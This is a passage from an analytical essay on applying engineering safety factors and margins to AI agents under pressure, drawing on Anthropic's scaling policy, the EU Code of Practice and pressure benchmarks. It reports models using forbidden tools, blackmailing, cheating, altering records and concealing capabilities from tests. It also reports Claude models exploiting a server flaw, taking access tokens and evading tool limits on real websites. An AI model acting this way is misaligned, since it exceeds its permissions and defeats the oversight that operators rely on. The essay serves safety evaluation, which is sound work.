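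*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) compares what the two approaches aim for with what they can achieve, and concludes that they complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson therefore consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

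For the office agent, it makes sense to use the reliability calculation to rank safety measures and a safety factor to decide whether to accept the agent. The calculation couldn't establish whether the agent fails once in 300 requests or once in 300,000, but a factor could provide a rule for acceptance that doesn't require knowing the failure rate.

But Doorn and Hansson's conclusion justifies using a safety factor, not any particular value for it. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as methods for making decisions from incomplete data, not as criteria for whether a decision is right. People use the rules because the rules are simple and because people can't or won't postpone the judgment. A structure that satisfies the rule can still be unsafe. Engineers trust the factor of 1.5 because of the record of aircraft built with it, and a new factor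 for AI agents would have no such record.

### Four conditions, and how AI compares

The histories of the two factors suggest four conditions under which experience can correct a number that began as a guess. People need a long record of results under the same rule, products similar enough for one product's record to apply to the next, a failure mechanism that stays the same, and a load they can measure.

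| Condition | Aircraft structures | Chemicals in food | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | Yes, since the 1930s | Long, but harm is hard to trace | No |
| Similar products | Largely | Only loosely | Copies of one version, but not successive versions |
| Stable failure mechanism | Mostly | Differs between chemicals | No evidence of one |
| Measurable load | Yes | Yes for doses, roughly for actual consumption | Not yet for pressure |

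Chemicals meet the conditions less well than aircraft do. Renwick's tentative separate factors ranged from 1.2 to 7,500, so a uniform factor of 100 would be far too large for some cases and far too small for others.

One advantage with AI agents is that two copies of the same model are more alike than two aircraft of the same type, so a failure in one office is direct evidence about all the others. But the copies may all fail under the same conditions, and much of the record loses its value when the developer retrains the model. An aircraft designer who changes the wing still works with metals whose properties are known from other aircraft, but nobody has yet identified a comparable property that carries over from one model version to the next and predicts the onset level.

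Cutting a safety factor is riskier than it looks when the record is short. Beal, a structural engineer, compares it to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. The mistake may show only many years later, after thousands of buildings have been built to the new standard. An AI developer could reach thousands of customers within days, long before rare failures came to light.

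The amount of computation used to train an AI model resembles a measurable load in engineering. AI policy's best-known numerical margin applied to this quantity.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) divided models into safety levels according to their dangerous capabilities. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example, would need stronger security and stricter controls on its use. The company committed to pausing training if a model was about to become too capable for the protections in place.

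A model's capabilities grow during training, but thorough tests take time and happen only at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold before anyone noticed. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same amount of computation counts as twice the effective compute.

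Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes at 99 units and is next tested at four times that, 396. The alarm comes late, but effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 during the evaluation before it reaches 600. Without a buffer, a model could pass at 599 units and reach almost 2,400 before the next test.

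The sixfold buffer therefore combines a factor of 4 for the interval between tests with a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Slightly insensitive tests can use up that 1.5. If they raise the alarm at 160 instead of 100, a model can pass at 159 and reach 636 by the next test, which is past the limit of 600. Anthropic explained why the buffer had to be larger than the test interval, but not why it should be exactly six. If the buffer proved larger than six and the model was not close to the next level of risk, the company could write new tests before it continued training.

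The buffer did not protect against bad dispositions, and Anthropic didn't design it to. The company reasoned that a thief could remove a stolen model's safety training for less than 1% of the training cost, so the safety levels described a model's knowledge and abilities, whether or not its training made it refuse dangerous requests. This makes sense for theft, but the buffer therefore doesn't measure how the model behaves under pressure. A model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute won't necessarily withstand six times the pressure. Two versions of the office agent could have the same effective compute but onset levels of 10 and 5.

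Anthropic noted that a misaligned model at a higher safety level might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities in some tests. Those tests might then give no warning, however large the buffer. The company also acknowledged that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on a model's capabilities, and suggested that higher safety levels might call for tests at every doubling or a larger buffer.

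### From a buffer to a strong argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, about 13 months after introducing it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The company still called a precise buffer an aspirational goal, but replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's capabilities.

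Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the fourfold interval but used it differently, requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The six-month interval replaced a three-month one that had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. The assessment had to show that the model was "sufficiently" far below the capability thresholds, and if the company couldn't show this, it would treat the model as though it had crossed them. This rule put the burden of proof on the developer, which a numerical buffer alone doesn't do.

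Version 2.2 also included a safety margin that wasn't expressed as a ratio. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic would accept evidence that the model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. These tasks are easier than AI research, so they served as an early warning without anyone having to estimate how many times harder the research was.

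Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, rewriting it completely. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, the argument must show that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably draw on a combination of restrictions on the systems, monitoring, tests of whether they could carry out such sabotage, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

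The argument therefore takes dispositions into account, which the sixfold buffer never did. But the policy doesn't specify how much pressure a system should withstand in the tests that provide this evidence. The policy is also less binding, since Anthropic recommends the strong-argument standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic does promise to delay its own development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

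Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses numbers to define some thresholds but states no numerical margin for how far below them a model must stay. For instance, models can cross the threshold for automated research by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Other developers may have stated a numerical margin in their own frameworks or in reports on particular models.

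### The European Code's "appropriate" margin

The European Union's guidance explicitly includes a safety margin but does not set its size. The European Commission (2025) publishes this guidance as a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

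Under Measure 4.1 of the official text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company must set criteria for acceptable risk and incorporate a safety margin when applying them. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
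- the assessments, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safety measures, which somebody might circumvent or switch off

Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe the margins in detail in a report to the EU's AI Office, as part of its case that the risks are acceptable. The company must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. Similarly, a scaffold's rating is valid only for the loads and conditions that its designer assumed. A recital in the same chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data can't yet fully assess.

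The Code leaves open both the size of the margin and its units. Companies must normally define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, the Code's counterpart to dispositions. But they may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Nobody can subtract one of these words from another, so a uniform numerical margin would first have required a common scale. METR (2025), an AI safety non-profit, drew up an example framework based on the Code, and it also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

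The office agent poses too little risk to fall under the Code, but it can show what a useful disclosure would contain. The developer might write that it expects a pressure of 4, that its interviews could understate this by 2, and that its tests could overstate the onset level by another 2. It would therefore accept the agent only if there were no failures up to pressure 8. It might add that the case no longer holds if a customer lets the agent negotiate with suppliers. A reader could then ask where each 2 came from and check a year later whether it was large enough, which would be impossible if the developer wrote only that its margin was appropriate.

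### Whether to leave the number open

The best argument for leaving the number open is Anthropic's, made when it dropped the buffer, that a precise figure would imply knowledge nobody has. A precise figure could also do harm. Developers might design their tests to satisfy it, and a company that met a sixfold buffer might feel safe even though its tests had missed the relevant capability. The risks in the Code vary so much that a single number would probably suit them even less well than the hundredfold factor suits all chemicals.

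Critics respond that words such as "appropriate" leave outsiders with little to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

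Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so an arbitrary number might well have scored better than a careful explanation of why no number was available. They accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technical uncertainty is so large. For the sixfold buffer, Anthropic did state in its changelog what it removed and why.

Still, the history of engineering weakens the argument that setting a number requires mature science. The hundredfold factor was arbitrary, and the Air Corps adopted 1.5 before anyone could calculate a failure probability for an aircraft. A fixed number was useful because people could see when someone departed from it and could compare it with experience. Anthropic dropped its factor of six after thirteen months, too soon to learn whether a factor of 1.5 was enough for everything except the test interval. The informal estimates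 that replaced it are harder to check against later results.

This argument is stronger for the office agent than for catastrophic risks. A firm could start with a factor of 2, limit the size of payments, record every near miss and revise the factor after a few thousand requests. If the factor was too low, the firm would lose some money and learn from it. Nobody can wait for failures to correct the factor when a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Developers could at least record how often later tests revealed capabilities that earlier ones had missed, and by how much. The Code's reference to the past accuracy of similar assessments is a step toward such a record. The record might eventually support a numerical margin for capabilities, because effective compute provides a rough scale for them. For the office agent, a factor of 2 has a clear meaning only if pressure 8 is twice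 as much as pressure 4.

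## Whether pressure on an AI system can be measured on a scale

A factor of 2 has a clear meaning on a scaffold because 600 kilograms is twice as much as 300, no matter who measures it. The developer of the office agent chose the numbers 4 and 10 by judgment. If the numbers only rank situations from less pressure to more, a colleague could label the same situations with different numbers. If the colleague squared every label, the expected pressure would change from 4 to 16, the onset level from 10 to 100, and the safety factor from 2.5 to 6.25, although the agent, the suppliers and the test results had not changed. If the colleague took square roots instead, the factor would fall to about 1.58, and the agent would no longer meet a required factor of 2.

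### What a factor and a margin assume

Temperature has a milder form of this problem. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50 degrees, have a ratio of 1.36, because each scale puts its zero in an arbitrary place. But a gap of 10 degrees Celsius is always a gap of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Since a safety margin is a difference, it needs a scale with equal steps. A safety factor, which is a ratio, also needs a true zero, where there is no pressure.

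Weight can be measured on a scale because loads add up. Two identical bricks weigh twice as much as one, and anyone can check this with a balance. Nobody has found a comparable way to combine two equal pressures on an AI system and get twice the pressure.

The order of the levels stays the same under any relabelling, because 10 is above 4 and 100 is above 16. The probability of failure also stays the same, because it depends only on how often the pressure reaches the onset level. But the developer calculated the 0.4% figure by assuming normal distributions on one particular scale. If pressure is normally distributed on the developer's scale, it isn't on the colleague's, so the choice of labels affects the calculation.

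If a factor of 2.5 is to protect anyone, three assumptions must hold, at least roughly:

- **A common scale.** A deadline at level 6 and a threat at level 6 put the same pressure on the agent.
- **A worsening response.** If the agent misbehaves at one level, it behaves at least as badly at every higher level. Otherwise passing at level 8 wouldn't rule out failure at level 5.
- **A stable onset level.** The level at which misbehaviour begins in tests is also the level at which it begins in use.

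### A common scale for deadlines, threats and losses

PropensityBench, the test with one safe and one forbidden tool, has an unusually detailed scale. Sehwag and colleagues divided each of its six kinds of pressure into five components and wrote eleven intensity levels for each component, most of them with a unit. For time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months at level 1 to under an hour at level 9, and the interval between progress checks from a month to a second. For self-preservation, the agent's chance of being replaced rises from at most 10% to at least 85%. The twelve messages in a run mix these components at increasing levels.

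The units help compare pressures within a single component, since everyone can agree that one hour is less than two, but they don't provide a way to convert one kind of pressure into another. The designers placed both a deadline of under an hour and an 85% chance of replacement at level 9, and the units don't establish that the two are equal.

Averaged over twelve models, the six kinds of pressure had similar effects. Models used the forbidden tool in 42.8% of runs when offered power and 49.0% under financial pressure, with the other four kinds in between. But individual models differed in which kinds affected them more. Claude Sonnet 4 used the tool more often when it was short of resources (17.3% of runs) than when its own continuation was at stake (9.7%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash used it less often when short of resources (70.3%) than when its continuation was at stake (80.2%). A developer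 who adjusted the labels until these two kinds matched for one model would make them match worse for the other. An exchange rate between kinds of pressure would have to be worked out separately for each model, and perhaps again after each retraining.

The scale's zero point is also doubtful. At level 0 the agent has received no pressure messages, but the safe tool already returns an error every time. A blocked task is itself a kind of pressure, so level 0 already includes some. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of runs at this level.

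Even where pressure has a unit, doubling it may not double its effect on behavior. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models chose internet memes to post about news events and earned "karma", a score based on upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims as fact. In one experiment, three models faced the same 33 events under different conditions. Doubling the karma target from 25,000 to 50,000 changed the share of harmful choices by −1 percentage point (uncertainty interval −10 to +8). Adding a rule that removed any agent that missed the target raised the share from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was worded calmly. Such a rule is either present or absent, so it cannot be doubled the way the target can.

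The effects of different pressures also don't simply add up. Jiang and Tang describe one run of their no-flight set-up, in which the user had to be in Tokyo by nine in the morning. The agent searched the rail routes, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried again, and finally booked a flight as an exception. When the researchers removed the signs of urgency, the agent reached the same dead end and refused. The effect of the dead end therefore depended on the urgency. This is only one case, but it resembles the office agent's failure at level 10, where several pressures occurred together.

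A common scale might instead come from inside the model. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern, which they labelled "desperation", that rose under pressure in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made blackmail and cheating more likely. If such a signal rose in the same way with deadlines, threats and blocked tasks, its strength could serve as a common unit for them, much as a load can be gauged by how far it bends a beam. The approach is promising, but a signal found in one version of one model would need recalibrating for the next, and most customers have no access to a model's internals.

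### Whether more pressure means worse behaviour

In most comparisons, models behave worse under high pressure than under low pressure. All ten models in the meme experiments chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach a high target to stay in the simulation, with increases of 7 to 26 percentage points and an average of 14.8. In PropensityBench, the average share of runs with a forbidden call rose from 18.6% without pressure messages to 46.9% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 37.1% to 79.0%. Jiang and Tang found that the share of applicable rules an agent followed fell under high pressure in all five models they tested, including from 0.711 to 0.545 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o also completed more of its tasks under high pressure, which suggests that it broke rules because doing so helped, and not merely because it was confused.

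A margin also requires behaviour to change in only one direction as pressure rises from one end of the scale to the other. PropensityBench can't detect a reversal, because it counts a run as a failure if the agent ever calls the forbidden tool. The share of failures therefore cannot fall from one message to the next, even if a stronger message would have made a fresh agent more careful.

On average, 35% of a model's failures came before any pressure message and another 23% after the mildest one. The last six messages accounted for only 11%. For GPT-4o, the first message produced 22% of all failures, the second and third about 4% each, and the sixth almost 10%. The steps in pressure may be very unequal, with the first by far the largest, or the easily swayed runs may fail at once and leave only the resistant ones for the stronger messages. A tester could distinguish between these explanations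 by giving each pressure level to a fresh agent.

Sakib and colleagues similarly built up their high-pressure condition one element at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share of harmful memes rose above its low-pressure rate.

| Pressure applied | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher karma target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 |
| Target and elimination rule | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 |
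| The same, and a history of losses | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 |
| The same, and blame for the losses | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 |

Two of the three models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, behaved worst in the second row, not the last. A tester who ran only the full package, assuming it applied the most pressure, would have underestimated their rates of harmful choices by 10 and 25 points, respectively.

These dips could be partly chance. The higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9.3 points on average here but had no visible effect in the experiment with 33 matched events, so results of this size evidently vary between experiments. In that experiment, adding aggressive wording to the elimination rule raised the share of harmful choices by 2 points, with an interval from −7 to +11. These experiments don't prove that extra pressure improves behaviour, but they also give no reason to think it doesn't,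 and a developer who relies on a margin needs such a reason.

The clearest reversal appears in *GAIN*, where offers of personal gain made leading models break rules less often. *GAIN* presented people and seven models with 1,200 business scenarios in which they could follow a rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which broke the rule in most scenarios without added pressure, also broke it less often when a bonus was at stake. In explaining one decision to comply, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the incentive but cited the risk to the whole organization. The Kawarada team, which built the test, suspects that training discourages self-serving behaviour.

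Pressure can also change which safe option a model picks. GPT-5 passed 31.3% of the scenarios to a superior when no pressure was added, and between 54% and 72% when it was. For the office agent, this would mean asking the approver, which is what the firm wants.

*GAIN* tests each kind of pressure at only one intensity, so it can't show how behaviour changes as a bonus grows. Its rules are also deliberately imperfect, and breaking one was sometimes reasonable. Still, the results suggest that a model may treat some pressures as a warning. For example, it might pay a supplier early after a polite request but become suspicious if the supplier offers a bribe or makes threats. This explanation also fits the portfolio cases, in which a return target led two models to break a cap that no model broke when explicitly asked to. If the office agent works this way, the most dangerous level of pressure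 may be below 10, in a situation that looks like ordinary business.

### Whether the onset level stays the same

For a beam, the onset level is the load at which it breaks. An agent acts partly at random, so its onset level depends on how many failures people will tolerate. One definition is the lowest pressure at which the failure rate exceeds a chosen limit.

The choice can reverse a comparison between models. In PropensityBench, GPT-4o's failures came at an average pressure level of 5.8 and Claude Sonnet 4's at 1.8. By that measure GPT-4o looks much sturdier, but it failed in 46.1% of runs, compared with 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining these rates with the timing of the failures puts the onset level for a 10% limit at about 1 for GPT-4o and about 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. With a 1% limit, none of the twelve models has an onset level above zero, because even the best of them, OpenAI's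 o3, used the forbidden tool in 2.2% of runs without any pressure messages.

Whatever the limit, the onset level depends on details unrelated to pressure. Giving tools harmless-sounding names nearly quadrupled o4-mini's failures. It also lowered the average level at failure from 5.8 to 3.4 for GPT-4o and from 1.8 to 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, but left Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of failures almost unchanged, at 77.8% and 78.6%. If renaming halved every model's onset level, a safety factor of 2 could cover the change. An effect that varies this much between models is much harder to cover with a standard allowance.

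This sensitivity may not be visible under ordinary conditions. Sakib and colleagues lowered the chance that a moderator removes a harmful post from 30% to 20%. In four models, this changed the share of harmful choices by no more than 3 percentage points under low pressure, but raised it by 8 to 17 points under high pressure. They also had three models advise a client instead of posting on their own account. Harmful choices rose by 9 points on average, even though the models had nothing at stake as advisers, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 27.3% to 48.5%.

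Pressure can also arise during the task, which complicates measurement. Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task beyond fifty steps and, separately, made its tools unreliable. Neither change involved a threat or an urgent message, but both lowered the share of requirements that the agents met. A scaffold's behavior doesn't change the weight of the bricks on it, but an agent that wastes its first hour on failed searches leaves itself less time to finish. The office agent might therefore start a request at pressure 4 and reach 8 through its own mistakes, and a clumsier agent might reach 8 more often.

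Pressure doesn't always build up in this way. In the meme experiments, the models adopted the riskier strategy from the first round, and their behaviour showed no clear trend afterwards. In PropensityBench, some models made over 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. A developer needs to know which pattern applies before deciding whether to test short tasks, long ones or both.

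### The website incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It considered the real-world impact minimal.

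Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server with a flaw, used that flaw to run commands there, and completed its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file on a local government's map site and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a protective length limit that Anthropic had built into some of the models' tools.

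The published descriptions mention no deadline, threat or impatient user putting pressure on these models. The obstacles were a broken tool, a fee and a length limit. On the office agent's scale, where a supplier who wants money today counts as 4, a developer would probably have rated each obstacle at 1 or 2. If that rating is right, the onset level was below the pressure of an ordinary working day, so there was no margin.

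A pressure rating is useful for setting a margin only if someone can give it before the failure. A blocked task may be a heavy pressure for a model trained to finish tasks, and the rating may have needed to be 9, but raising it because the model failed infers the pressure from the failure. An engineer who raised the estimated load every time a beam broke would conclude that every broken beam had been overloaded, and would never learn that a beam was weak.

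People could have named the kind of pressure beforehand, since both PropensityBench and Jiang and Tang's experiments include tools that fail. Anthropic had also identified recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task when it investigated earlier cybersecurity incidents. But nobody could have used a scale to predict how much a broken university tool would push this particular model. In the same investigation, Anthropic also found a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet. A model that mistakes the real internet for an exercise can have a lower onset level under the same pressure, because breaking a rule seems to matter less in an exercise.

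Some of the incidents hardly involved pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. In a different evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Clearer instructions or a disabled submit button would have protected against these failures, but a safety margin offers no protection against a failure that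 occurs at zero pressure.

The incidents show that models can fail under low pressure, but not how often, because the press reports don't give the number of runs in which a model met a similar obstacle and stopped. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents. If companies also recorded the obstacle, the instructions and the time the model had left, developers could begin to estimate the pressure that agents face outside planned tests.

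### A separate margin for each kind of pressure

A developer can avoid the need for a common scale by setting a margin for each kind of pressure in its own units, much as structural codes use separate factors for different loads. The record for the office agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of pressure | Worst expected in use | Worst tested without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment deadline | 2 hours away | 15 minutes away |
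| Loss to the firm if payment is late | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Absence of the approver | 1 day | 5 days |
| Threat from the supplier | Late fee | End of the contract |

The first three rows have real units, so the factors of 8, 10 and 5 don't depend on anyone's labels. But they are factors in minutes, dollars and days, and a fifteen-minute deadline may not put eight times as much pressure on the agent as a two-hour one. The last row contains only an ordering. Even so, the table is more useful than a single factor of 2.5. A customer whose suppliers set ten-minute deadlines can see that nobody has tested the agent with deadlines that short. The developer can also check for dips by running tests at one hour and at thirty minutes, instead of assuming that the shortest deadline is the hardest.

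Combinations of pressures are a serious difficulty for this approach. The office agent failed when several pressures coincided, and it might have passed a separate test of each. PropensityBench and *GAIN* also apply one kind of pressure at a time, apart from the blocked tool in PropensityBench and the conflict built into every *GAIN* scenario. Six kinds of pressure at three intensities (none, mild and strong) give 729 combinations, and each would need many runs. Structural engineers combine loads too, but they know how weights add. A developer could concentrate on combinations that occur in real offices, such as an angry supplier and an impatient manager. This is sensible as long as everyone understands that the remaining combinations are untested.

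The other difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the kinds of pressure. PropensityBench has six, *GAIN* has five, and Jiang and Tang sort theirs into three broad groups while noting that others may emerge elsewhere. The lists overlap only partly. *GAIN* includes appeals to loyalty and fairness, which PropensityBench lacks, but omits weak oversight, which PropensityBench includes. After its models improved on earlier tests involving blackmail, Anthropic described new cases in which models altered records, hid a code change or coached a human to act for them. The motives in such cases included protecting another model. A table drawn up for the blackmail tests would have listed replacement and conflicting goals, but not this motive.

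Large factors in the other rows can't make up for a missing one, since an agent that withstands a deadline eight times shorter than expected may still give way to an appeal nobody tested. For a general-purpose agent that thousands of firms use in different ways, this objection nearly rules out any claim that the margins cover all pressure. The objection is weaker for an agent that only pays invoices, because its developer can go through a few years of payment disputes, note what suppliers and managers did, and test those situations. The firm can also keep some pressures away from the agent. When Jiang and Tang shielded the planning part of an agent from urgency and tool failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of rule-following under high pressure shrank from 0.224 to 0.125, although GPT-4o's shrank only from 0.166 to 0.146.

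## What a finite number of tests can show

A safety margin depends on a limited number of test runs, however the developer measures pressure. Suppose the office agent receives 3,000 payment requests at pressure 8 and never pays without approval. The agent may never fail at that pressure, but an agent that fails on average once in 5,000 requests would also pass all 3,000 more than half the time.

### The rule of three

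Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a request. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, since an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Even with a low bound, a widely used system could fail many times.

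| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this calculation to a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate. The paper limits this bound to cases drawn from the same mixture of four language models.

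The 95% figure also holds only if the developer tests one agent once. An agent that fails in 0.1% of requests has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 requests in a row. If the developer tests twenty versions that are all this unreliable, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and a report on that version alone would look the same as a report from a developer who tested only one.

Independence is harder to guarantee. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 situations with 30 runs each, and the agent either always or never fails in a given situation. The repeats then add no information, so the bound is 3/100, or 3%. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

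Language models behave partly like this. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) ran the same prompts many times. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it found a 90% probability that, for at least one prompt, the model responded safely less than 2% of the time. But on a set of household tasks, the agent failed four tasks in a single run, two of which it solved in at least 10 of 15 attempts. A developer who has a fixed number of runs and wants the rule of three to hold should therefore use a new situation for each run.

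### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Software engineers encountered these limits long before language models existed. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. However, it is difficult to show that a particular program meets the requirement.

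In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average about once every 10 billion hours. The average wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

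Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

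Testing takes less time for an agent that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a day to the aircraft target would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The office agent handles perhaps a few difficult requests a week, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so 3 million simulated requests may be feasible. But someone also has to check every result, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than running the test. If an automated judge notices only half of the violations, n tests with no detected violations support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

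Adding a second system to check the first may not solve the problem, because the two may fail together. If an agent and an AI checker each miss one bad payment in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli showed why testers can't simply assume independence. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and most likely not notice. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everyone. For instance, a well-forged approval email might fool both the agent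 and its checker.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, provide very low confidence in AI systems. They recommend adding a guard, a component that checks the system's actions and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Payment software that refuses any transfer without a second signature is an example of a guard.

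### Harder tests instead of more tests

The rule of three does not account for how difficult the tests were. A testing margin is meant to use this information, because an agent that passes at pressure 8 should be even safer at pressure 4. Under strong assumptions, this can give a much lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose the onset level follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 2, as in the reliability calculation. After 300 clean runs at pressure 8, the failure rate at that pressure is bounded at 1%, so the average onset level must be at least 12.65. The failure rate at pressure 4 is then at most about 8 in a million. The developer would need almost 400,000 clean runs at pressure 4 to support the same bound with the rule of three.

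But nearly all of this gain comes from the assumed distribution. If the developer assumes only that more pressure never improves behaviour, the 300 runs support a bound of 1% at pressure 4, the same as at pressure 8. And in some of the experiments described earlier, models did behave better under more pressure.

Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection about software in general. Engineers can infer that a machine will work in normal conditions from its survival in harsher ones only if its behaviour is continuous and the stress factors can be identified. Software normally meets neither condition. It tends to fail on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than because some stress is too high. They therefore considered stress testing useful mainly for finding bugs, not for estimating reliability.

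### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability of future failure instead of a bound. They found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running equally long again before it fails. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the office agent would have a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 without one, and only about a 1% chance of handling the next 300,000.

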